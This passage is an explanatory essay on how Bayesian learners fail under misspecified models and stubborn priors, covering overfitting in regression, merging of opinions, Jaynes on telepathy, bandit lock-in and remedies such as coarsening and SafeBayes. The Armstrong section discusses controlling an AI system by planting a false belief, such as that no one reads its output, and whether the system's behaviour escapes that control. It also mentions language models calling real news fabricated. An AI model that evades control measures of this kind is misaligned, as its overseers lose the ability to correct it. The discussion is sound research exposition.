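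Only the mixture's mean could fit the data perfectly, though Müller and colleagues say this of the mixture itself. In the outer thirds, the mixture gives equal probability to a value near 0 and a value near 0.8, while the real values are all near 0.4. A learner judged on the probability it gave to each observation would be right to avoid the mixture. The coin is a cleaner example because its mixture gets the whole distribution of the next toss right.

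A more flexible prior does not always help. Müller and colleagues also fit a Gaussian process, a prior over a wide range of smooth curves, to between 10 and 400 points from a step function. With few points, its 95% interval was wide enough to cover most of the step, but with more points, the interval narrowed around a curve that was too smooth.

### When Bayesian inference overfits

In the coin example, the posterior finds the closest hypothesis on the list, but Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show that this can take a very long time, even in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers, called predictors, and treats the remaining error as random noise.

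Their learner had 50 predictors and compared 51 models, which used none of the predictors, the first one, the first two, and so on. Only the first four predictors affected the outcome, each with a weight of 0.1. All 51 models assumed that the noise had the same variance for every data point. This was true in the control runs, where the variance was 1/40. In the other runs, a coin toss decided whether each point was "easy", meaning that every predictor and the outcome were zero, with no noise. The remaining points had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average was still 1/40.

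The learner was therefore wrong only about the noise. Its hypotheses included the true weights, and the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence used them. The easy points lay exactly on the correct line. In a 2017 journal version under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen stress that the data contained no outliers, the usual cause of problems in this kind of regression.

Averaged over 30 runs of each kind, standard Bayesian inference did very well in the control runs and badly in the runs that included the easy points. In the latter, the posterior favoured models with far too many predictors, and the learner's predictions were less accurate than the posterior implied. Over roughly the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the closest hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 predictors than with 50. The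 increase did not affect the control runs. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the learner would never recover with an unlimited number of predictors. They could not test this directly, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that permanent failure can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

The failure comes from how the posterior combines hypotheses. No single hypothesis allows the noise to vary, but a mixture of them can imitate varying noise. When dozens of weights are uncertain, the learner's forecasts are spread out where the predictors are large, but can be very narrow where the predictors are all zero, because the weights make no difference there. Half of the data were at zero, so the learner gained more log-likelihood there than it lost by using bad weights elsewhere. For a while, its mixed forecasts had a higher log-likelihood than the best single hypothesis,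 which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression.

Hypercompression also lets the learner detect the problem. After about 90 data points, the mixture's lead over the best hypothesis was so large that it had less than a one in ten trillion chance of occurring under the learner's own prior. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, but a statistician could run it.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say that further work must show whether the same problem occurs with real data. But the problem persisted when the setup changed. A uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results, and easy points close to zero, instead of exactly zero, caused a smaller version of the problem. Several non-Bayesian model selection methods, including some forms of cross-validation, also had severe trouble with the same data. Giving the likelihood less weight in Bayes' rule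 restored good predictions.

### Whether two learners come to agree

Bayesians often answer the complaint that priors are subjective by saying that shared evidence will bring people into agreement. The best-known result supporting this is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out in detail. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for an endless stream of observations, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the agents' opinions merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as they both watch the stream and update. If the reverse also holds, so that neither agent rules out anything the other allows, then merging has probability 1 under P too.

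The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio converges to a finite positive number (with probability 1 according to Q). Once the ratio barely changes, both agents are giving new observations about the same probability, so their forecasts must nearly agree.

In QuantEcon's example of failure, one agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, and another is certain that the probability is 0.75. Their forecasts for the next toss will always differ by 0.45. Neither agent excludes any finite sequence of heads and tails, so no toss can surprise either of them the way a blue ball would. But each does exclude the possibility that the share of heads in an endless sequence tends to the other agent's number.

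Agents who are willing to learn can also fail to agree, as a variation on the earlier coin example shows. Ann allows only 0.3 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, with prior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Ben allows only 0.4 and 0.7, with prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both therefore begin by forecasting heads with probability 0.5. As they watch a fair coin being tossed, Ann's posterior concentrates on 0.6 and Ben's on 0.4, the hypotheses closest to the true value of 0.5. Their forecasts end up 0.2 apart, even though both started with the correct forecast, saw the same tosses and updated without error.

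Priors that cover every possible bias avoid this. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gives it 0.89. Both have prior densities spread over all values between 0 and 1. After 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. The theorem does not apply to this coin, because a prior density gives the exact value 0.65 zero probability. QuantEcon derives the agreement from a separate result about how posteriors narrow as data accumulate.

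### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

If the learner only needs to give high probability to what happens, ordinary updating limits how much worse it can do than any hypothesis H it considers. The learner's probability for all the data is an average over hypotheses, weighted by their priors, so it is at least the prior of H times the probability that H gives the data. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of H by at most −log P(H), however many observations it sees and whatever process produces them. For the coin learner with equal priors, the total loss is at most 0.69 above that of the 0.6 hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian inference is fine for tasks such as data compression, even with a wrong model.

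For other purposes, it depends on whether being close in KL divergence also means being good at the task. In linear regression with normally distributed noise it does, because for a hypothesis with noise variance σ²,

expected log loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + 1/2 × log(2πσ²)

For any fixed σ², the weights that minimize log loss also minimize squared error. The best σ² then equals the actual squared error, so the closest hypothesis's predicted error is also correct. In the experiments with easy points, the closest hypothesis would therefore have been good enough, and the problem was how long the learner took to find it.

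In other problems the closest hypothesis is the wrong one to use. Jewson points out that KL divergence is very sensitive to rare observations, because the loss −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about the weather, and treats days as independent:

| | Sun | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True frequency | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Sharp hypothesis | 60.5% | 39.5% | one in a billion |
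| Vague hypothesis | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The sharp hypothesis is almost exactly right on 99 days out of 100. But one snowy day multiplies the odds of the vague hypothesis by a hundred million, which cancels about 140 ordinary days of evidence for the sharp one. Snow falls every 100 days on average, so the posterior converges on the vague hypothesis. That is the better choice for somebody who must always be prepared for snow, but it is useless for deciding whether sun or rain is more likely tomorrow.

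The closest hypothesis can also give the right estimate with the wrong amount of confidence. Suppose a learner estimates an average from measurements it believes have a standard deviation of 1, when the true standard deviation is 3. Its posterior centres on the correct average but is only a third as wide as it should be. With a flat prior, its 95% intervals contain the true average only about 49% of the time, whatever the sample size. Jewson describes the general result that Bayesian intervals no longer have their stated coverage under misspecification.

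When a learner acts on its beliefs, its actions can affect which data it sees, and so which hypothesis is closest. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note that the behaviour of such learners sometimes never settles down.

The posterior only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so it doesn't show whether the closest one is good enough. Odds of 800 to 1 for 0.6 mean that 0.6 did much better than 0.3. If the coin is fair, a learner that took those odds as a reason to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads would lose 10 cents per ticket on average. The learner could find the mistake by checking 0.6 directly against the data. If the probability of heads were 0.6, a thousand tosses should give about 600 heads, and the roughly 500 that a fair coin produces would be more than six standard deviations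 too few.

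## Why contrary evidence can leave an earlier belief in place

A misspecified learner can drift towards a wrong belief as data accumulate. A learner can also start with a wrong belief and keep it through any amount of evidence that seems to count against it. This persistence is called lock-in, and it does not require a mistake in applying Bayes' rule. An ideal learner may put the contrary evidence down to error or fraud, or it may avoid the actions that would have produced the evidence. (Networks trained by gradient descent can lock in too, for other reasons.)

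### Explaining the evidence away

Suppose a man says he can foresee which of ten numbered balls a stranger will draw from a bag. If he is guessing, he will be right one time in ten. If he can see the future, he will always be right. He will also always appear to be right under the deception hypothesis, which covers both cheating and record-keeping mistakes in his favour. A learner gives foresight a prior of one in a billion, deception a prior of one in a thousand, and guessing the rest.

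| Correct predictions in a row | Guessing | Deception or error | Foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 2 million |
| 6 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| 30 | almost 0 | 99.9999% | 1 in a million |

The run of successes almost rules out guessing. But deception and foresight predict each success equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the odds stay at a million to one against foresight. The probability of foresight rises a thousandfold as guessing becomes less likely, then levels off.

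Setting the prior for foresight to zero hardly changes the rest of the table. All the probability that guessing loses goes to deception, and both learners give the man almost the same chance of being right next time.

The learner needs an observation that deception and foresight predict differently. It could repeat the test in another town with a new bag and a sealed prediction, so that a cheat would do no better than a guesser. Each success with these controls multiplies the odds of foresight against deception by ten. Six successes bring the odds to even, and nine bring them to a thousand to one in favor of foresight. Without the controls, a thousand successes would not have changed the odds.

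The learner may also suspect that someone has found a way around the controls. Suppose it assigns one thousandth of its deception probability to cheats who could do that. Such cheating then has a prior of one in a million, a thousand times the prior of foresight. Because these cheats would also succeed under the controls, the probability of foresight stops rising at about one in a thousand. The learner will accept the claim only if the controls rule out so much deception that what remains is less probable than foresight.

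The learner with a zero prior for foresight can only shift probability to these more elaborate cheats. If it has also ruled those out, it will keep forecasting one success in ten under the controls, no matter how many times the man succeeds.

### Jaynes on telepathy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a real example in his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), under the heading *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. According to a report published in 1954, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. With a one-in-five chance of guessing each card, the expected number was 7,420 with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above it.

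Jaynes compares chance with the hypothesis that telepathy gave her a success rate of 25.36%, the rate she actually achieved. The log-likelihood ratio is the number of guesses times the KL divergence between the two rates:

37,100 × [0.2536 × log(0.2536 / 0.2) + 0.7464 × log(0.7464 / 0.8)] ≈ 314

The data therefore favour telepathy over chance by a factor of about e^314, or 10^136. Recalculation confirms Jaynes's numbers and his warning that the usual bell-curve approximation would exaggerate this factor by more than eight orders of magnitude. Choosing the success rate after seeing the data inflates the factor, but too little to change the conclusion. Spreading the prior evenly over every possible success rate would divide the factor by only about 180.

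Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at −100 decibels, which is odds of one to ten billion, since every ten decibels is a factor of ten. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, about 2,700 guesses at Stewart's success rate would have brought those odds to even. After all 37,100 guesses, the odds would have been about 10^126 to one in favour of telepathy. Jaynes imagines a researcher who reaches this conclusion and is angry and dismayed that other people still don't believe it.

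Reported successes in telepathy experiments can leave people unconvinced because they are also considering other explanations. Stewart, the subject of the experiments, might have used a small mirror, the experimenters might have left out her bad days, or somebody might have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even when the error is innocent. He estimates that perhaps 100 such hypotheses are worth considering, and he finds each more plausible than telepathy. If each also predicts the reported data about as well as telepathy does, the posterior probability of telepathy is below 1 in 101. More results of the same kind would not change that, so Jaynes concludes that this kind of experiment could never convince him. He adds that later evidence about these experiments supported deception.

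He also says that such reports have the opposite of their intended effect, which is only partly right. Deception gains most of the probability, but the report can still make telepathy more probable than before. If his 100 deception hypotheses had a combined prior of one in ten million, the report would raise the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. A report makes a claim less probable only if the report was more likely to appear with the claim false than with it true.

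### How one report can drive opinions apart

The same distinction matters for Jaynes's explanation of polarisation, which the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces. He describes two people, Mr A and Mr B, who disagree about a proposition and both learn that somebody has made a claim. They may disagree about what that shows.

Suppose a bank announces that its customers' money is safe. Mr A thinks there is a 60% chance that the bank is sound, and he expects 80% of sound banks to announce this but only 20% of troubled ones. Mr B puts the chance at 40%, and he expects the announcement from 30% of sound banks and 60% of troubled ones. After hearing it, Mr A is 86% confident that the bank is sound and Mr B is 25% confident. Their disagreement has grown from 20 percentage points to 61, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

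A reader of the blog post objected that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, because a false one might be exposed, so the claim should always move a listener a little towards accepting it. That holds for some sources but not for Mr B's banks, which speak up mainly when they are in trouble. If he had thought sound and troubled banks equally likely to make the announcement, he would have stayed at 40%.

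Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions does not rule out this kind of divergence. Forecasts may move apart before they come together, and the theorem does not guarantee agreement about facts that the observations never settle. Jaynes thinks scientists agree quickly because they trust each other's experiments. He says only about one reported experiment a decade is wrong, but that estimate is surely far too low. He thinks people have good reason to expect deception in politics, but leaves open whether distrust alone can keep them from agreeing.

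### When dismissing the evidence is correct

This resistance is usually a good thing, since most reports of seemingly impossible events are false. If the learner's odds of a million to one against foresight are accurate, accepting foresight after a run of uncontrolled successes would be a mistake in all but about one case in a million. The learner should therefore remain unconvinced by such evidence, even though it will be wrong in the rare case where the claim is true.

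Jaynes gives an example of that rare case. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore because stones falling from the sky seemed absurd to anyone who knew mechanics. Many, including Laplace, changed their minds after a fall at Laigle, France, in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Exaggeration or a mistaken witness could not easily explain the fragments, so they served the same purpose as the controlled test in the foresight example.

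Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for estimating the frequencies in a signal, and found that it improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thinks other researchers would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once. They found the larger claim less plausible than the idea that Jaynes and Bretthorst were charlatans. The two won them over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

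In both cases the sceptics had a low prior, and it delayed them. A prior of zero would have made the mistake permanent.

### An agent that cannot believe in an assassination

To explore how a zero prior affects behaviour over time, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. Before the event, this prior makes the agent dangerous. If it were in charge of security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home because it sees nothing to guard against.

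Just after the shooting, a system that had ruled out an assassination would decide that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded and the body was a double's. Some language models similarly call real news fabricated. The system would also forecast poorly, because it would expect conspirators to confess and the forgeries to be exposed. When neither happened, it would conclude that the conspiracy was extraordinarily thorough and start to expect new evidence to point to an assassination too.

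If the agent kept investigating and found no trace of a conspiracy, it would eventually consider a miracle more probable, such as the gunman missing and the president's head exploding at the same moment for unrelated reasons. If it then looked for other miracles and found none, it would settle on a single miracle that will never happen again, and would expect almost the same future observations as everybody else.

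The agent recovers because its prior gives positive probability to a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the truth. If the single undetectable miracle had a prior of one in a trillion, the limit from the last section implies that the agent's total log loss would exceed that of the miracle hypothesis by at most 28, however long it investigated. If the agent had excluded conspiracies and miracles too, the films might have been a zero-probability event, and its posterior would have been undefined under Bayes' rule.

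An agent can forecast its observations accurately and still make bad decisions. Suppose an agent is certain that no one will ever murder the president, so it leaves the president unguarded, and a murder follows. Even if the agent's forecasts later recover, they recover too late to protect the president. If it then served as a juror, it would have to acquit anyone accused of the murder, whatever evidence the prosecution produced, because it would still be certain that no murder had happened.

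In the discussion that followed, Armstrong suggested that the agent's errors would be worst after a moderate amount of investigation. Disbelieving in the assassination would hardly change most people's lives. A disbeliever who looks into it a little comes to believe in incredibly efficient government conspiracies, and may apply that belief elsewhere. The disbeliever would have to investigate for a very long time before the error was limited to belief in a single miracle.

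Readers asked why the agent would never question its own sanity, and suggested that it could review its reasoning and correct the original mistake, as people do. That would solve the problem, but it would require the agent to revise its prior, and Armstrong's agent can change its mind only by Bayesian updating, which doesn't allow that. He was interested in such agents because designers might try to control an AI system by giving it a false belief, for instance that nobody will ever read its output. If the system's behaviour can return to normal while the false belief remains, designers may not be able to control it this way for long.

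### Choices that keep the evidence away

Unlike Armstrong's agent, which has plenty of contrary evidence to explain, a learner that chooses its own actions may never see any. Researchers often study this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines.

Suppose machine A pays a dollar on half of all plays, and the learner knows this. Machine B either pays a dollar every time or never pays, and the learner thinks there is a 5% chance that it pays every time. The learner discounts future rewards by 10% a turn, so a dollar on the next play is worth 90 cents now.

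Playing A forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 dollars. The alternative is to try B once and then stay with the better machine. If B pays every time, this is worth 10 dollars. If B never pays, the learner loses a turn and goes back to A, which leaves it with 0.9 × 5 = 4.50 dollars. The average is

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.50 ≈ 4.78 dollars

So the learner plays A. The result contains no information about B, so the learner still gives B a 5% chance and makes the same choice on every later turn. If B does pay every time, the learner loses an average of 50 cents a turn.

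This kind of lock-in can occur without a near-zero prior or an alternative explanation for the evidence. A single play of B would settle the question, but the learner has no reason to play it. If the 5% estimate is accurate, the learner is also right not to try B, since 19 out of 20 such machines never pay.

In this example, a more patient learner is willing to try B at a lower probability that it pays every time. If γ is the present value of a dollar paid on the next play, trying B is worthwhile when that probability is above (1 − γ) / (2 − γ). This threshold is about 9% when γ is 0.9, and 1% when γ is 0.99. But it stays above zero for any γ below 1, so a small enough positive probability doesn't justify the test.

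The calculation assumes that the learner loses at most one turn by running the test. If the learner thought that touching B might permanently break both machines, being patient could make it more cautious, because it would have more to lose.

### Dogmatic priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how extreme this fear can be. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives positive prior probability to every computable environment, so it follows Cromwell's rule about as thoroughly as a learner can. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions), because it is a weighted average of the policy's future rewards.

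A universal mixture is a weighted average of all these environments, with every weight positive. The choice of weights is AIXI's prior. According to the theorem, for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε above zero, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, that makes AIXI follow π for as long as the value of doing so under ξ is above ε, because the action π prescribes is then the only optimal one under ξ′.

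To prove this, Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The new mixture puts most of its weight on ν:

ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

If ε is 0.01, ν starts with odds of 100 to 1 against ξ. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. While it follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 100 to 1.
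2. If it deviates, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε / (1 + ε), which is just under 0.01.
3. If it follows π, it gets the same value under ν as under ξ, and by assumption that value is above 0.01.

The agent therefore keeps following π, even if π earns only 0.02 and some other policy would earn 1. As with deception and foresight, the evidence does not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Here the agent could find out which is true with one action, but it believes that the action would probably lose it all future reward.

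The mixture ξ doesn't have to be improbable for this to work. With ε at 0.01, it keeps about 1% of the weight. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm whose average reward is above zero. In a task where AIXI must predict a sequence of zeros and ones, the prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third answer right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

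AIXI still learns to predict the results of what it does, and its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But it does not generally learn the value of actions it never takes, so it can correctly predict everything it observes and still be wrong about the alternatives. When a learner only has to predict a computable sequence, switching to another universal prior of the usual kind (one that comes from choosing a different universal computer) changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee exists for AIXI, which must also act.

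The result has exceptions. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is unaffected by the threat of later punishment. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in a class of environments where they can always recover from mistakes, provided they look further and further ahead.

One could object that nobody would choose such a strange prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal computers behind their examples should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes of environments that exclude ξ itself, by giving each environment a copy that punishes deviation and putting much more weight on the copy. Leike and Hutter also describe a more general cause of the problem. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, before it knows much,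 so it relies on its prior and may never explore enough to correct it.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with the dogmatic prior above would eventually draw a hypothesis that doesn't include the punishment, and try something new.

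Exploration can be harmful, though, and the objection that resistance is often correct applies here too. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance converges to the best available from wherever it is. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it cannot leave, because the best available performance there may be very poor. If the environment really is ν, a single exploratory action leaves the agent with no reward for the rest of its life.

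## Priors and updating rules designed to leave room for surprise

Exploration helps only if the learner's prior and updating rule let the new data change its beliefs. Ortoleva's learner switches to another prior only after a surprise. Other designs prepare the learner for surprises in advance, but each has a drawback.

### Probability held in reserve

A small change repairs the learner that allows a coin only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. Give 1% of the prior to a third hypothesis, under which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and split the other 99% evenly between the original two. For a fixed bias b, the probability of h heads in n tosses is

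P(h | b) = n! / [h! (n − h)!] × b^h × (1 − b)^(n − h)

Averaging this over all values of b gives 1/(n + 1), so the third hypothesis makes every number of heads equally likely.

| Result | Probability under 0.6 | Probability under the third hypothesis | Posterior of the third hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.0103 | 0.0099 | 1.9% |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.00000000003 | 0.0010 | 99.9998% |

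After 100 tosses, the probability of the third hypothesis has nearly doubled, but only because 0.3 has been effectively ruled out. Its probability relative to 0.6 has not increased. If half the tosses continue to land heads, the two become equally probable after about 320 tosses. After 1,000, the third hypothesis is by far the most probable, and the learner forecasts heads with probability 0.5.

Reserving 1% of the prior for a third hypothesis barely worsens predictions if the original list was right. The new learner gives any sequence at least 99% of the probability that the old one gave it, so its total log loss is at most about 0.01 higher. But the reserve covers only the patterns that the third hypothesis describes, so the new learner would still miss an alternating pattern, as Lindley's scientist did.

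### The catch-all hypothesis

To cover everything, the learner would have to give the probability it holds in reserve to a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is right. But nobody can calculate how probable the data are under that hypothesis. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised a related objection with the Bayesian L. J. Savage in a discussion published in 1962, which *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reproduces. Probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of possibilities, and Barnard thought nobody could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data.

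*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times as likely with a careless kitchen as with a careful one, but even a careless kitchen had only a 0.032% chance of producing it. It then occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive.

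Suppose she had given a catch-all 1% of her prior at the start and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Its posterior would depend on x, the probability of five positives if the explanation is "something else":

| Value of x | Posterior of the catch-all |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% |
| 1/32 | 66% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.6% |

She has no basis for choosing among these values, because "something else" could be anything from contaminated strips to a fault that makes positive tests rarer.

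The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a learner should include a catch-all hypothesis but give it no numerical prior. Earman discussed the idea in a 1992 book and described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability. He was dissatisfied with this, partly because each later theory would get a smaller share. If a catch-all started with 10% and each new theory took half of what remained, the tenth theory would start with about 0.01%. He also doubted that the procedure could describe scientific revolutions, which bring in radically new theories.

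Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony and leave both numbers blank. Write τ for the prior of the catch-all and x(E) for the probability it gives to the evidence. For a hypothesis H on the list,

P(H | E) = (1 − τ) × P(H | the list is complete) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E) includes the unknown term τ × x(E), so the inspector can't calculate this posterior. But τ and P(E) are the same for every hypothesis on the list, so they cancel when she compares two of them. When she thinks of contaminated strips as an explanation, she splits that hypothesis off from the catch-all, assigns it a prior retroactively, and compares it with the others in the same way. With equal priors, the five positives favour contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to one. Even if she had thought contamination a thousand times less likely than a careless kitchen beforehand, she would now favour it by about three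 to one.

This answers Earman's first worry, because a catch-all with no definite prior has no fixed amount of probability to use up. But the inspector can only compare the explanations on her list, or give them probabilities that assume the list is complete. Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept this limitation. It matters a lot to someone who has to decide whether to close the restaurant, since the decision may depend on how likely it is that the real explanation is still missing from the list.

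Letting old evidence support new hypotheses creates another problem. After twenty tosses of a coin, somebody could propose that the coin was bound to produce the sequence it did. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, compared with about one in a million for a fair coin. The next toss may refute it, but then somebody can propose another. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's learner loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, because new false, overfitted hypotheses can keep being added forever. The paper's remedy constrains the priors of new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner itself did, so that only later predictions can count in its favour. Under this rule, the inspector's five positives would not support the hypothesis that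 her strips were contaminated. She would have to run a new test, for example on a dish she knew to be clean.

### Heavy-tailed distributions

A learner can give every possible value a positive density and still handle a surprise badly. Suppose it has a standard normal prior for a quantity, and so expects a value within a few units of 0. An instrument whose errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 1, then reads 20. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Neither the prior nor the reading supports 10, which is ten standard deviations from both the prior mean and the reading. The posterior would have been just as narrow if the instrument had read 0.

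The posterior peaks where the slopes of the log prior and the log likelihood cancel. Take a normal prior centred on 0 and a reading of 20 with normal noise, both with variance 1. The reading pulls the estimate θ towards 20 with a strength of 20 − θ, and the prior pulls it towards 0 with a strength of θ, so the two balance at 10. Because each pull grows with distance, the estimate stays a compromise however badly the prior and the reading conflict.

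The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + θ²), and its pull toward the centre is 2θ/(1 + θ²), which is strongest at a distance of one unit and then weakens. At a distance of 20, the pull is only about 0.1.

| Prior | Noise | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | 10 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 19.9 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.1 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 10 |

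If only the prior is Cauchy, the learner accepts the reading and practically ignores its earlier belief. If only the noise is Cauchy, it treats the reading as an error. If both are Cauchy, the mean is 10 again, but the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 20, with less than 8% of its probability between 5 and 15. This two-peaked posterior seems the most sensible answer for a learner with no reason to trust one source over the other.

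Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied when a conflict between the prior and the data makes a Bayesian learner discard one of them. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of such work. The designer has to decide in advance which one the learner should discard when they conflict. If the prior rests on years of careful measurement and the instrument is cheap, the heavy tails belong in the noise distribution.

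Heavy tails also weaken prior information that was correct. A standard Cauchy prior gives a 13% chance to values more than 5 units from the centre, while a standard normal prior gives them a chance of less than one in a million. A learner with good reason to use the normal prior would lose much of what it knew by switching to the Cauchy. O'Hagan and Pericchi found that the theory of heavy tails had been proved mainly for models far simpler than those statisticians routinely use, although Gagnon (2021) has since studied heavy-tailed priors in regression.

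### Giving the data less weight

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

posterior of H ∝ prior of H × (likelihood of H)^ζ

Each observation then counts as a fraction ζ of an observation. After 100 tosses of a fair coin with 50 heads, the original two-bias learner favours 0.6 by about 800 to 1. With ζ = 0.1, it would favour 0.6 by only about 2 to 1. But a fixed exponent only slows the growth of these odds, which would reach about 800 to 1 after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads.

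Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, therefore use an exponent that shrinks as data accumulate. They imagine that the model generated some ideal data, which a small corruption then turned into the data the learner sees. The learner shouldn't condition on the ideal data being identical to the observed data, since it knows they may differ. It should condition only on their being close, meaning that the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies is less than some amount R. As R is unknown, Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a tempered one with

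ζ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. The data then count as nζ observations, which is close to n when n is small and never exceeds α.

To choose α, the statistician must decide how much corruption to expect. If corruption might shift a fair coin's share of heads by about ε, the corresponding divergence is about 2ε², which suggests α = 1/(2ε²). For ε = 0.02, α is 1,250.

Miller and Dunson test this on a learner that gives a probability of 1/2 to the coin being fair and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. The coin is fair, but faulty recording makes heads appear 51% of the time. For sequences with exactly that share of heads, their formulas give these probabilities that the coin is fair:

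| Tosses | Standard posterior | Coarsened posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 96% |

If 56% of tosses land heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.3% in the long run. It never reaches zero because the learner gives the data at most the weight of 1,250 tosses.

If the tosses were recorded perfectly, this cap discards good data. After a million accurate tosses, the coarsened posterior for the coin's bias is about 28 times as wide as the standard one. No number of tosses would distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one. Miller and Dunson consider this the method's main disadvantage.

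The two-bias coin shows both sides of the tradeoff. With α = 10, the learner's forecast for a fair coin settles at 0.498, because it never gathers enough evidence for either 0.3 or 0.6 to dominate, and the mixture of the two happens to be right. But if the coin's true bias is 0.6, one of the two biases the learner considers, the forecast settles at 0.56 and never reaches the true value.

Coarsening helps most with large datasets, because they can expose even trivial faults in a model. In another of Miller and Dunson's examples, the data come from two skewed groups, but the model assumes every group follows a symmetrical bell curve. As data accumulate, the standard posterior favours more and more groups, while the coarsened one settles on two. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applies the method to cell measurements, where samples are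 huge and groups of cells rarely have the exact shape the model assumes.

SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's proposed remedy for their overfitting problem, chooses the exponent from the data instead. For each candidate exponent, it goes through the observations in order. At each step, it uses the tempered posterior from the earlier observations to compute a weighted average of the individual hypotheses' log losses on the next one. It then selects the exponent with the lowest total loss. In the overfitting experiments, the combined forecast did well even though the individual hypotheses did badly, and scoring the hypotheses separately reveals this. SafeBayes therefore chooses a small exponent, which keeps the posterior from concentrating on bad hypotheses.

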